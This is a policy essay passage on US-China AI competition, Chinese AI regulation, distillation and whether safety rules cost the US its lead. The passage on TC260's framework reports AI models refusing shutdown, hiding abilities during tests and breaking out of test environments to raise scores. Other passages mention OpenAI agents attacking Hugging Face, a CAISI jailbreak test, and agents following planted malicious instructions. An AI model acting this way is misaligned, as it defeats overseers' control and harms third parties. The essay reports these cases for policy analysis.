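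Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument therefore weakens some versions of the China argument more than others. The fear that Beijing will reach AGI first and rule the world depends on Beijing trying to build AGI, or at least being ready to seize a private company's success. His argument does less to weaken the fear that Chinese companies would overtake American ones during a six-month pause, because those companies would only have to keep improving, whatever their government believes about AGI.

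He doesn't dismiss the danger of a decisive lead either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it "plausible" that AI could at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely. But he worries that Americans will create the race by preparing for it. If Chinese leaders see Washington treating AGI as a weapon, they may decide that they need it too, and the American fear will then look justified. This is close to Kaufmann's circular reasoning, except that here acting on the claim can make it true. Samm Sacks heard an early sign of this at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the opening of Trump's AI plan, about a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

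### Underestimates and honest mistakes

Defenders of the warnings can answer that experts have often underestimated Chinese labs. The 2023 estimate of a two-to-three-year lag was at least ten months too long. In early 2025 Amodei counted one Chinese company near the frontier, but by December Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek had models that scored within a point of one another on Epoch AI's index. NDTV reported that Britain's AISI also found the gap narrowing in 2026. Then Kimi K3 surprised people who had settled on an estimate of six to eight months.

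An official who warned in 2023 that China was closer than the experts thought would have been right, but China has still not taken the lead. The gap has shrunk and grown again several times without closing.

Even a mistaken warning can be honest. Rosenberg notes that officials usually face worse consequences for understating a threat than for overstating it, so they err towards alarm without intending to deceive. According to the Cato Institute, security organisations exaggerate threats to protect their own position, and new leaders learn to repeat the claims because it seems politically safe or because they have come to believe them.

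Planning for the worst case can also be reasonable. If losing the lead would be a disaster and needlessly delaying a safety law would be a nuisance, a cautious official who thinks China is four to nine months behind should prepare for four. Kaufmann calls this "ordinary conservatism" and distinguishes it from inflation. But the official should still tell Congress "four to nine", because a legislator who hears only "four" can't weigh the risk for herself. The same caution also has to apply to other disasters. Planning for the worst about China but for the best about an uncontrolled American model is the double standard on Kaufmann's list.

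People who sincerely raise an alarm can also come under pressure to adopt policies they don't want. Rosenberg recalls that after President Truman described communism as a global threat to win aid for Greece and Turkey, Republicans used the same logic to demand aid for the Chinese Nationalists. In 1948 Truman approved money that he expected to be wasted. Similarly, Trump's officials told Americans that whoever wins AI wins, which gave critics such as Mitt Romney an argument against letting Nvidia sell chips to China.

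## How China regulates its own AI

The China argument assumes that Chinese developers would carry on at full speed while American ones held back. Khosla, who opposed SB 1047, was right that no American law would make China follow the same rules. But China has had binding AI rules since 2022, and companies need government clearance before they open a chatbot to the Chinese public, while California's SB 53 does not require such clearance.

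### The binding rules since 2022

China has no general AI law, although three groups of legal scholars have drafted model versions. Regulators have instead written a new rule for each kind of AI as it spread. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026) describes the first three of these rules.

The March 2022 rules covered recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees. Companies had to review how their algorithms worked, protect personal data and give users some control. Companies whose services could influence public opinion also had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" extended regulation to AI-made text, images, audio and video. Companies had to verify their users' identities, keep records and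 label anything that people might mistake for real.

China's measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. They set standards for training data, privacy, discrimination and accuracy, and introduced the pre-launch checks that burden developers most.

Later rules added less. Since September 2025, companies have had to mark AI-generated content with a visible label and with hidden data in the file. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new clause on AI, but AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, concluded that the clause created no new legal requirements.

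China's rules on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which imitate a person, took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government agencies issued the rules, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Companies must assess the safety of a companion service and report to the provincial regulator before launching it, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. In March, regulators also issued measures on the ethical review of AI work. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, groups these two sets of rules with new ones on AI agents and sees a shift from broad principles towards detailed rules based on risk.

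### What a developer must do before launch

A Chinese developer can train a model without the CAC's permission. The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. Before offering a service to the public, a developer must complete a security assessment and a filing if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any general chatbot could.

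The standards for the assessment come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its 2024 document on basic security requirements for generative AI became the basis of a national standard in November 2025. In the 2024 version, the process works roughly like this:

1. The developer samples each source of training data and rejects any in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. Staff then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole collection, of which at least 96 percent must pass.
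2. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It tests when the model declines to answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of the questions it ought to answer.
4. The developer submits the results through the provincial office of the CAC. Officials may question the model themselves before the national office completes the filing.
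5. Once the service is open, the developer must display the model's name and filing number.

The refusal test includes both questions a model must refuse and questions it must answer, so a model that declined every question would fail the second half. The questions it must answer include some on China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass simply by blocking every political subject.

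An app that only calls a model someone else has filed can follow an easier process and register with the local office. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered another 955 apps or features, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on filings for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of June were 988 and 598 (Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026)). The regulator completed about two filings a day over those four months, and the pace was rising slightly.

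These counts leave out companies that failed or gave up, and they don't show how long the successful ones waited. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed at its first attempt without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months. Baidu showed Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, partly because the government was still writing the rules. A large company that has filed several models probably gets through faster than a newcomer. This evidence supports only a rough estimate of weeks to months.

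### Compared with an American frontier law

China's AI rules impose heavier requirements at release than the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois do, but lighter ones before release.

| | Chinese filing for public generative AI | American frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Providers of public services that could sway opinion, whatever their size | Mostly a few developers with very large models and revenues |
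| Approval before launch | Yes, in practice | No |
| Who sets the pass mark | Standards committee and regulator | The developer |
| Main concerns | Political content, discrimination, privacy, commercial wrongs | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Models used only inside the company | Exempt | Developer must report on catastrophic risks |
| Likely delay to a release | Weeks to months | Days to a few weeks |

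Of the bills before Congress, the MONITOR Act is closest in form to the Chinese filing. Chinese companies also have to wait for approval, so the bill's opponents could hardly call the wait a burden their Chinese competitors don't face. They could still argue that Chinese officials check for different things.

Carr argues that the Chinese mechanisms perform some of the same functions as the outside evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies. That is true of checking products before public release, but the CAC's filing requirement does not cover training or unreleased models.

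### Rules that protect the state

A defender of the premise can accept all of this and still argue that China's rules control speech without restraining dangerous AI. On this view, a Chinese developer spends months on paperwork and on training its chatbot to give acceptable answers about Taiwan, but can still build any system it wants.

The standards give this objection a good deal of support. The first group of the 31 risks covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongs, other people's rights, and reliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The list does not include help with a biological weapon or the loss of human control over a model. A filter that hides criticism of the government protects the government but makes citizens less safe. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI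 Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies, because the Party's political goals remain central to it.

Tests of Chinese models show the same imbalance. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards) in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI tested the downloadable model without any filters DeepSeek adds to its own app, so the results are a fair guide to what anyone who downloads the model can do with it, but weak evidence of what a user in Shanghai would see.

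Beijing has also relaxed its rules when they threatened growth. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, while the final version asked them to take effective steps to improve it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that the draft rules on AI companions might place substantial new burdens on companies, and noted that they went well beyond content control to address wider risks to society. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found that the final companion rules softened several requirements, though they strengthened protections for children and banned virtual partners for minors.

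Like China, New York and Colorado have softened AI rules, in both cases after the governor had signed them into law. But Chinese officials can loosen or tighten rules faster, because they do not need a vote. In July 2021 regulators stopped approving new video games, and they did not resume until April 2022. An office that completes two AI filings a day could stop just as suddenly. The existing rules are therefore a poor guide to how China would behave in a crisis, whether one expects it to loosen or tighten them.

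### What China does about extreme risks

China's fullest official treatment of extreme risks is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee published it on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, though a document with this many contributors must have taken much longer to prepare. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that its pace and direction might exceed what people can predict and control. One passage describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of the test environment into real outside systems to raise a test score. The breakout closely resembles the OpenAI incident that alarmed Amodei.

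TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and has revised it every year. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) interprets version 2.0 as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. Version 3.0 adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents and calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks.

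But the same document calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority". It also covers more than an American reader might expect of an official document on AI safety. Along with the danger of a rogue model killing people, it lists foreign export controls as a security risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

The framework is also not law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told state television that companies don't have to follow it but that regulators can judge them by it (CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, admitted that China still lacked regular professional testing of safety guardrails and for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components (CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). State media had an incentive to present the system as complete, so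 his admission is strong evidence that it isn't.

It is harder to say how much China's leaders worry about losing control of AI. Xi Jinping spoke publicly of the danger in July 2026, which DigiChina's *Forum* considers his first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. The *Forum* adds that neither the speech nor other signals make clear whether he means what AI safety researchers mean by it. One specialist interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought that Chinese leaders were considering the subject but had not made up their minds. Some of their advisers have reached a view. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control of AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon.

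Leading Chinese developers have also signed a set of safety commitments through CAICT, a government-backed institute, and renewed them in 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, developers agreed to publish the level of risk at which they would stop. The article adds that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too. The best Chinese example at the time came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which worked with Concordia AI to publish a plan for managing extreme risks, along with the results of its own tests.

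Testing has since grown. CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks (AI Safety in China). ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register their models for assessment in June and July 2026, with certificates to follow. Registration is voluntary, so a company can choose not to submit a weak model.

Safeguards in Chinese models are improving from a low base. The think tank that played down loss of control had earlier found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate protection against use in cyberattacks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, although it also monitors models from outside China. In August it found that risk scores had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. By October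 it was reporting that Moonshot had limited Kimi's use for offensive hacking and that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had a new safety department. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, likewise thinks that Chinese companies are finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

Publishing a model's weights undoes much of this work. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages because the model is nearly as good at hacking as American models. The company presented it as a tool for defenders, with some justification, since Hugging Face had used its predecessor to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after American models refused to help. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also acknowledged it could not control how people modified the model once its weights were public. TC260 identifies the same weakness in its framework,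 so the Chinese government knows about it and still allows the releases.

### Superintelligence or adoption

Whether Chinese rules would ever restrain frontier training depends partly on what Beijing wants from AI. Others share Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's view that it is not racing to AGI. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that since DeepSeek's R1, the government had put more emphasis on using AI for economic growth, spreading it through the domestic economy and becoming self-sufficient in the technology behind it. The analyst Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian, have little or no connection to the army, and concentrate on civilian uses.

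Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 an official US commission on relations with China advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. A Chinese counterpart would support the claim that Beijing is in the same race, but nobody has publicly identified one. A secret programme is possible, but one on that scale would need a large share of the country's scarce advanced chips, and Chinese companies would notice the shortage.

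Triolo's point about civilian companies is weaker than he suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic are civilian companies too, and American officials expect military advantages from their work. If a Chinese company reached AGI while developing office software, the government could take an immediate interest.

The better argument for doubting Chinese restraint doesn't depend on a race to superintelligence. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies (The News International, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). A government can care mainly about using AI in factories and hospitals and still refuse to let Washington decide how good its models may become. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, believes cooperation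 will eventually be necessary but rates China's willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments as low (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*).

The September 2026 summit fits this view, since it produced a hotline but no slowdown. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Channing Lee, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence". Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. If he described China's position accurately, Beijing didn't want a slowdown either.

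An interest in adoption could still make Beijing easier to bargain with. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories can benefit for years from the models it already has, so it would lose less from a halt to frontier development than a government whose plans all depend on superintelligence. But a halt would also leave American companies ahead, and Chinese officials care about that whatever their plans for industry.

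### How much of the premise is left

Chinese developers must pass a government check that American developers do not face, and it can take months, so the claim that they run unhindered is false. This weakens the China argument most when opponents of regulation use it against modest rules. Chinese companies have narrowed the gap while waiting for officials to approve their chatbots, which makes it hard to believe that American companies would lose their lead by publishing safety frameworks. A defender of the argument can reply that a fast follower copes with delay more easily than a leader does, because it can copy the leader while it waits. That may be true, but the effect would have to be very large for a few days of American paperwork to let China win.

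If the United States paused training unilaterally, China's filing rules would not slow Chinese developers any more than they do now. The formula for the new lead counts only *additional* Chinese delay. The filing rules have applied since 2023, so a measured gap of four to nine months already includes any delay they cause. The rules don't restrict training, and no other Chinese regulation would force a slowdown, though Chinese developers might slow down because they had less American work to copy.

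The filing rules may mean that China is closer to the United States in AI than it looks. Suppose a Chinese company finishes a model three months after its American rival and then waits two months for clearance, while the American company releases its own at once. The releases are five months apart, although the Chinese researchers are only three months behind. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because many Chinese models are released abroad as downloadable weights, perhaps without that wait. Still, if a campaigner cites China's strict rules to defend an American pause, an opponent could cite the same rules as proof that the American lead is smaller than the published figures.

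China would be better placed than Washington to limit its own companies quickly under a mutual pause, because its regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can already make more than a thousand AI services wait for approval. However, the CAC now inspects finished chatbots, and it would have to learn to inspect data centres to enforce a pause.

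## Whether safety rules weaken or strengthen the American position

According to the China argument, every week that an American developer spends on safety gives China a week to catch up. Some critics reply that good rules cause almost no delay. Others accept that rules would slow developers down but think the country would still be more secure, because the rules would prevent attacks, accidents and thefts that would do more harm than a slightly smaller lead.

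### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, makes both replies. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks this belief depends on three assumptions: that a short period of fast, unregulated development can produce a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country more secure even if it deploys AI with few safeguards.

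Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead comes partly from test scores. During 2024, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test, even though private investment in AI that year was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Abiri attributes this to how easily AI spreads, as computing gets cheaper, developers publish models and methods, and researchers change jobs. In 2022, 47 percent of top AI researchers had done their undergraduate studies in China.

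The scores exaggerate the convergence, because both tests had become too easy for the best models. Abiri is still right that any single advance gives the United States a lead of only months. But defenders of the China argument need the same premise, because a delay of a few months can use up a lead that short. Abiri answers that a country would be accepting "permanent risks for temporary benefits". However, American developers have stayed ahead since 2023 by releasing new models as Chinese companies matched the old ones, so a series of temporary leads can last for years.

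On delay, Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help innovation. (He confusingly labels the belief he is attacking the "low drag assumption", though it holds that the drag is high.) Most of his evidence comes from outside AI law:

| Example | Abiri's evidence | Weakness as a guide to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| British "sandbox" where financial firms test products under supervision | Approval took 40 percent less time than usual | Compares one kind of regulation with another |
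| US drug approval | Median review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms | Still longer than the American lead in AI |
| California's zero-emission car mandate | It helped to create Tesla | The benefits took years to arrive |
| IBM's standards for tracking data | Clearing outside data took 58 percent less time | A company programme, not a law |
| Survey of institutional investors | 57 percent saw clear rules as the main catalyst for growth | The survey was about digital assets |

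The drug figures support the other side, because a ten-month wait for approval could erase the United States' whole lead. Abiri also cites a review of 58 studies as confirming that environmental rules drive innovation, but environmental law is a poor guide because its benefits can come too late. A carmaker can lose a year to redesigning its engines and profit from the new ones for a decade, whereas the China argument is about who is ahead during that first year. Abiri admits that bad rules do harm, and says the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. His conclusion about delay is sounder than his evidence for it, since the three state frontier laws probably delay developers by only days or a few weeks.

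Abiri considers the security risks of disinformation and hacking in the near term, biological weapons within one to three years, and loss of control after that. He argues that governments need regulation to deal with all of them, such as labels that record where a video came from and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Recent events support part of this. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), a news summary, reports Anthropic's disclosure in September that people in China, Russia, Iran and elsewhere had used Claude for hacking, surveillance and fraud, and to support weapons development. Those users could switch to a Chinese open-weight model, but if that model is four to nine months behind, safeguards on American models keep the best tools from them for that long.

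Abiri goes too far when he concludes that deregulation fails at every stage. A Russian intelligence unit that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can ignore American rules for developers. Rules for American social media platforms or DNA suppliers would still work against it, because the unit has to get past those rules to do damage.

### Rules worth having whatever China does

Sunstein (2026), a Harvard law professor, compares AI safety rules to the Clean Air Act in *AI Regulation and the China Question*. He argues that it would be wrong to deny Americans cleaner power stations until China has them, because the pollution harms people at home. He also thinks it would make no sense to exempt AI companies from fraud or libel law until China applied similar law to its own companies. He would extend this reasoning to a new federal commission that could protect property rights and cybersecurity.

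DNA screening fits his argument well. If a company in Boston refuses to make the genetic material for a dangerous virus, Americans are safer no matter which country's AI model helped design it. A ban on discrimination by hiring software also protects people at home, though if it discourages adoption, that still counts against it.

The argument for American safety rules is weaker when the same harm can come from abroad. Suppose, using invented figures, that American and Chinese developers each have an independent 4 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 7.8 percent. A law that halves the American risk lowers the total to 5.9 percent, so it helps even if China does nothing. But if the law also convinced Chinese companies that they could win, and they became less careful and raised their risk to 6 percent, the total would rise back to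 7.9 percent.

Sunstein warns that a rule against AI cyberattacks could backfire if it held back AI that defends against them. He supports his commission only if its rules don't endanger American interests, so the China argument still applies to any rule that would sacrifice much of the American lead. In a comment on the essay, a reader named Matt Reardon replied that the current debate is about rules strong enough to make people feel secure against extinction. Such rules would restrain the same work that might let one country win everything.

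### Would China slow down too?

The cost of those stronger rules depends on how Chinese developers make progress. Take an American lead of eight months and an American delay of two. If Chinese developers advance independently, they keep going during the delay and the lead falls to six months. If they are pure fast followers, able only to reproduce what American companies have already done, each Chinese model still arrives eight months after the American one it copies, and the lead stays at eight. If a share *s* of the American delay passes on to China, then

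new lead = 8 − 2 × (1 − s)

so a share of one half would leave seven months.

*AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* likens the two countries to a speedboat pulling a water skier, who has to slow down when the boat does. Even a pure follower wouldn't slow down at once, though, because it would still have eight months of American work to copy. The table gives the American advantage in ability, counted in months of progress at the normal rate:

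| Months since the delay began | If China advances independently | If China is a pure follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 |

The follower keeps improving until month eight, then has nothing new to copy for two months. Someone who fears a war over Taiwan this year would not be much reassured that the American advantage will recover next year. The delay would affect a follower sooner if it mainly distils the newest models instead of reproducing older methods.

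The effect also depends on what the rule delays. Unlike a halt to training, a law that delays a finished model's release for two months of testing lets its developer use the model in the meantime, while anyone hoping to distil it has to wait. This slows Chinese research more than American research, so the American lead inside the laboratories could grow, though the developer would lose two months of sales.

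### The distillation accusations

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of depending heavily on American models. The agencies wrote that these Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development and said it made the work significantly faster and cheaper. The Chinese companies used a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", to get round American companies' restrictions.

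The dates don't fully support the agencies' account. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. Later versions of V3 could explain the discrepancy. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot used significant data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in early June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July. The data may have improved K3 considerably, but K3 is so large that Moonshot must have done most of the training work before Fable 5 was available.

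Anthropic had published its own figures in February, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make much difference. Moonshot's 3.4 million and MiniMax's 13 million, he says, might together have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve the later stages of training. Lambert still doubts that distillation was crucial, because the best models now need a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts.

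Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers in Shanghai used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

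China answered the agencies the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models. It had made the same charge in July, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The ministry was defending distillation more than denying that it happened. The foreign ministry instead credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has used the issue to bring Congress and the executive branch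 behind one agenda, which could be true even if every accusation is accurate.

Each government's account of China's AI progress undercuts its own side of the argument over a pause. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, as Trump's own security agencies say, slower American releases would slow China too, which weakens his case against a slowdown. A unilateral American pause would set the United States back more if China's progress comes from self-reliance, as its foreign ministry claims.

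### How much do Chinese developers copy?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how companies with a tenth of their rivals' compute might keep up. It concludes, from patchy evidence, that distillation could let them match broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Scott Alexander's rule of thumb is that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years. By that rule, distillation would be worth about 6 to 11 months if "several" means three. That could help explain why Chinese models trail by less than China's chip shortage would predict.

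Epoch AI is more doubtful about how much copying methods helps. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, but even a company that knows exactly how a rival built a model needs perhaps three months to train its own version, and the rival keeps improving in the meantime. Copying also goes both ways, because American developers read Chinese papers. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they only copied.

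Theft is harder to measure because successful thieves have good reason to conceal it. Abiri mentions a 2023 breach that exposed details of OpenAI's internal work but doesn't attribute it to China.

Chinese developers rely partly on American work, so an American delay would slow them too. A fair guess is that a short delay would set them back by a quarter to a half as long, so a two-month delay would cut an eight-month American lead to between six and a half and seven months. Nobody has measured this share. It would probably shrink during a long pause, because Chinese developers would have time to find substitutes for what they used to copy.

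### Security duties and the cost of an accident

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that it is too early to know whether safety rules slow America down relative to China or speed it up. One of his reasons is that the rules could make model weights harder to steal. He calls SB 53 the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation on the books, because it requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights. But the law sets no standard for that protection, so a developer could comply by accurately describing poor defences, though few would want to publish such a description.

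Even a small improvement in security could make up for the delay the law causes. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and a Chinese theft of the best American model would erase the whole lead. A law that delays developers by three days would then preserve more of the lead, on average, than it uses up if it lowers the chance of that theft by more than about 1.2 percentage points. If the theft would erase only half the lead, because the thieves would still have to learn how to build the next model, the law would need to lower the chance by more than about 2.5 points.

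Public access creates a different security problem. Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* adds that some Chinese researchers, many with ties to the army or defence industry, have worked on distilling models without being detected. Securing unreleased weights does not prevent this. Developers would have to verify their customers' identities and monitor for suspicious patterns of use. The American agencies recommended such monitoring in September.

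Alexander also favours chips that report their location, which would help officials find smuggled ones. In his rounded version of the Institute for Progress's projections, ending smuggling would raise the ratio of American to Chinese new compute in 2026 from 10 to 31. By his rule of thumb, that would add about 6 to 12 months to America's lead, although trackers would not stop all smuggling and the projections cover only one year's new chips. None of the three state frontier laws requires chips to report their location.

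His other main reason is that governments overreact to disasters. He thinks even a minor AI catastrophe could do to the industry what the September 11 attacks did to aviation, so a law that halved the chance of one would probably be worth 1 percent of training costs. If an accident would lead Congress to halt training for six months, a law that delayed training by three days but made such an accident 1.7 percentage points less likely would save time on average. This reverses the opponents' worry that modest laws lead to stricter ones.

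The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was a partial test of Alexander's argument. Members of Congress proposed much stricter bills afterwards, but none had passed by early December, so an overreaction is far from certain. SB 53 had been in force for months before the attack and didn't prevent it. Alexander's argument supports only rules that make accidents less likely, and requiring a published safety plan may not do that.

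### If AI speeds up AI research

Opponents can reply that past leads are a poor guide because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If AI systems did most of that work, each generation could speed up the development of the next, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. If research became ten times faster, an eight-month lead would equal 80 months of progress at the old rate, and a two-month delay would give up 20 of those months.

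A gap that large might be decisive. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, report fears that a superintelligent system could find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the rival unable to retaliate. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such an attack even if a superintelligence planned it.

Chinese developers might also find it harder to keep up. Epoch AI notes that leading companies could keep their strongest models to themselves, leaving rivals with less to distil. Companies with more chips could run more AI systems as researchers, so the gap might widen even if the difference in compute stayed the same. A delay just before that happened could set American companies back significantly, although the same advantage in chips would help them regain lost ground.

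Companies that copy a leading model can sometimes overtake it. In April 2026 the White House claimed that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's Sonnet model, which was at one point better than the Opus model that he thinks helped train it. scaling01 puts Kimi K3 at the frontier in writing efficient code for AI chips, a skill directly useful in AI research. Epoch AI thinks that a company can overtake only through its own innovations, but that catching up by copying makes this easier. In a long unilateral pause, Chinese companies could finish copying what was available and then move ahead with their own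 ideas.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should race for a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it for safety during the intelligence explosion. Amodei's September 2026 plan follows similar reasoning. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the lead became decisive, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use the lead for safety. A race would leave researchers less time to learn how to control such systems, and it would matter little which country was ahead if they failed.

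Faster research makes haste more dangerous and increases the progress lost to delay. At ten times the ordinary speed, a company that skipped one month of checks would miss ten months' worth of changes to its models. Whether it could pause for checks and stay ahead would depend on its lead. With an eight-month lead, American developers could spend two months on safety and still be first, provided Chinese developers were not speeding up even more. With a one-month lead, they could not, unless China paused too. A law that delayed them by three days would use up one month of ordinary progress, out of the 80 months in an eight-month lead.
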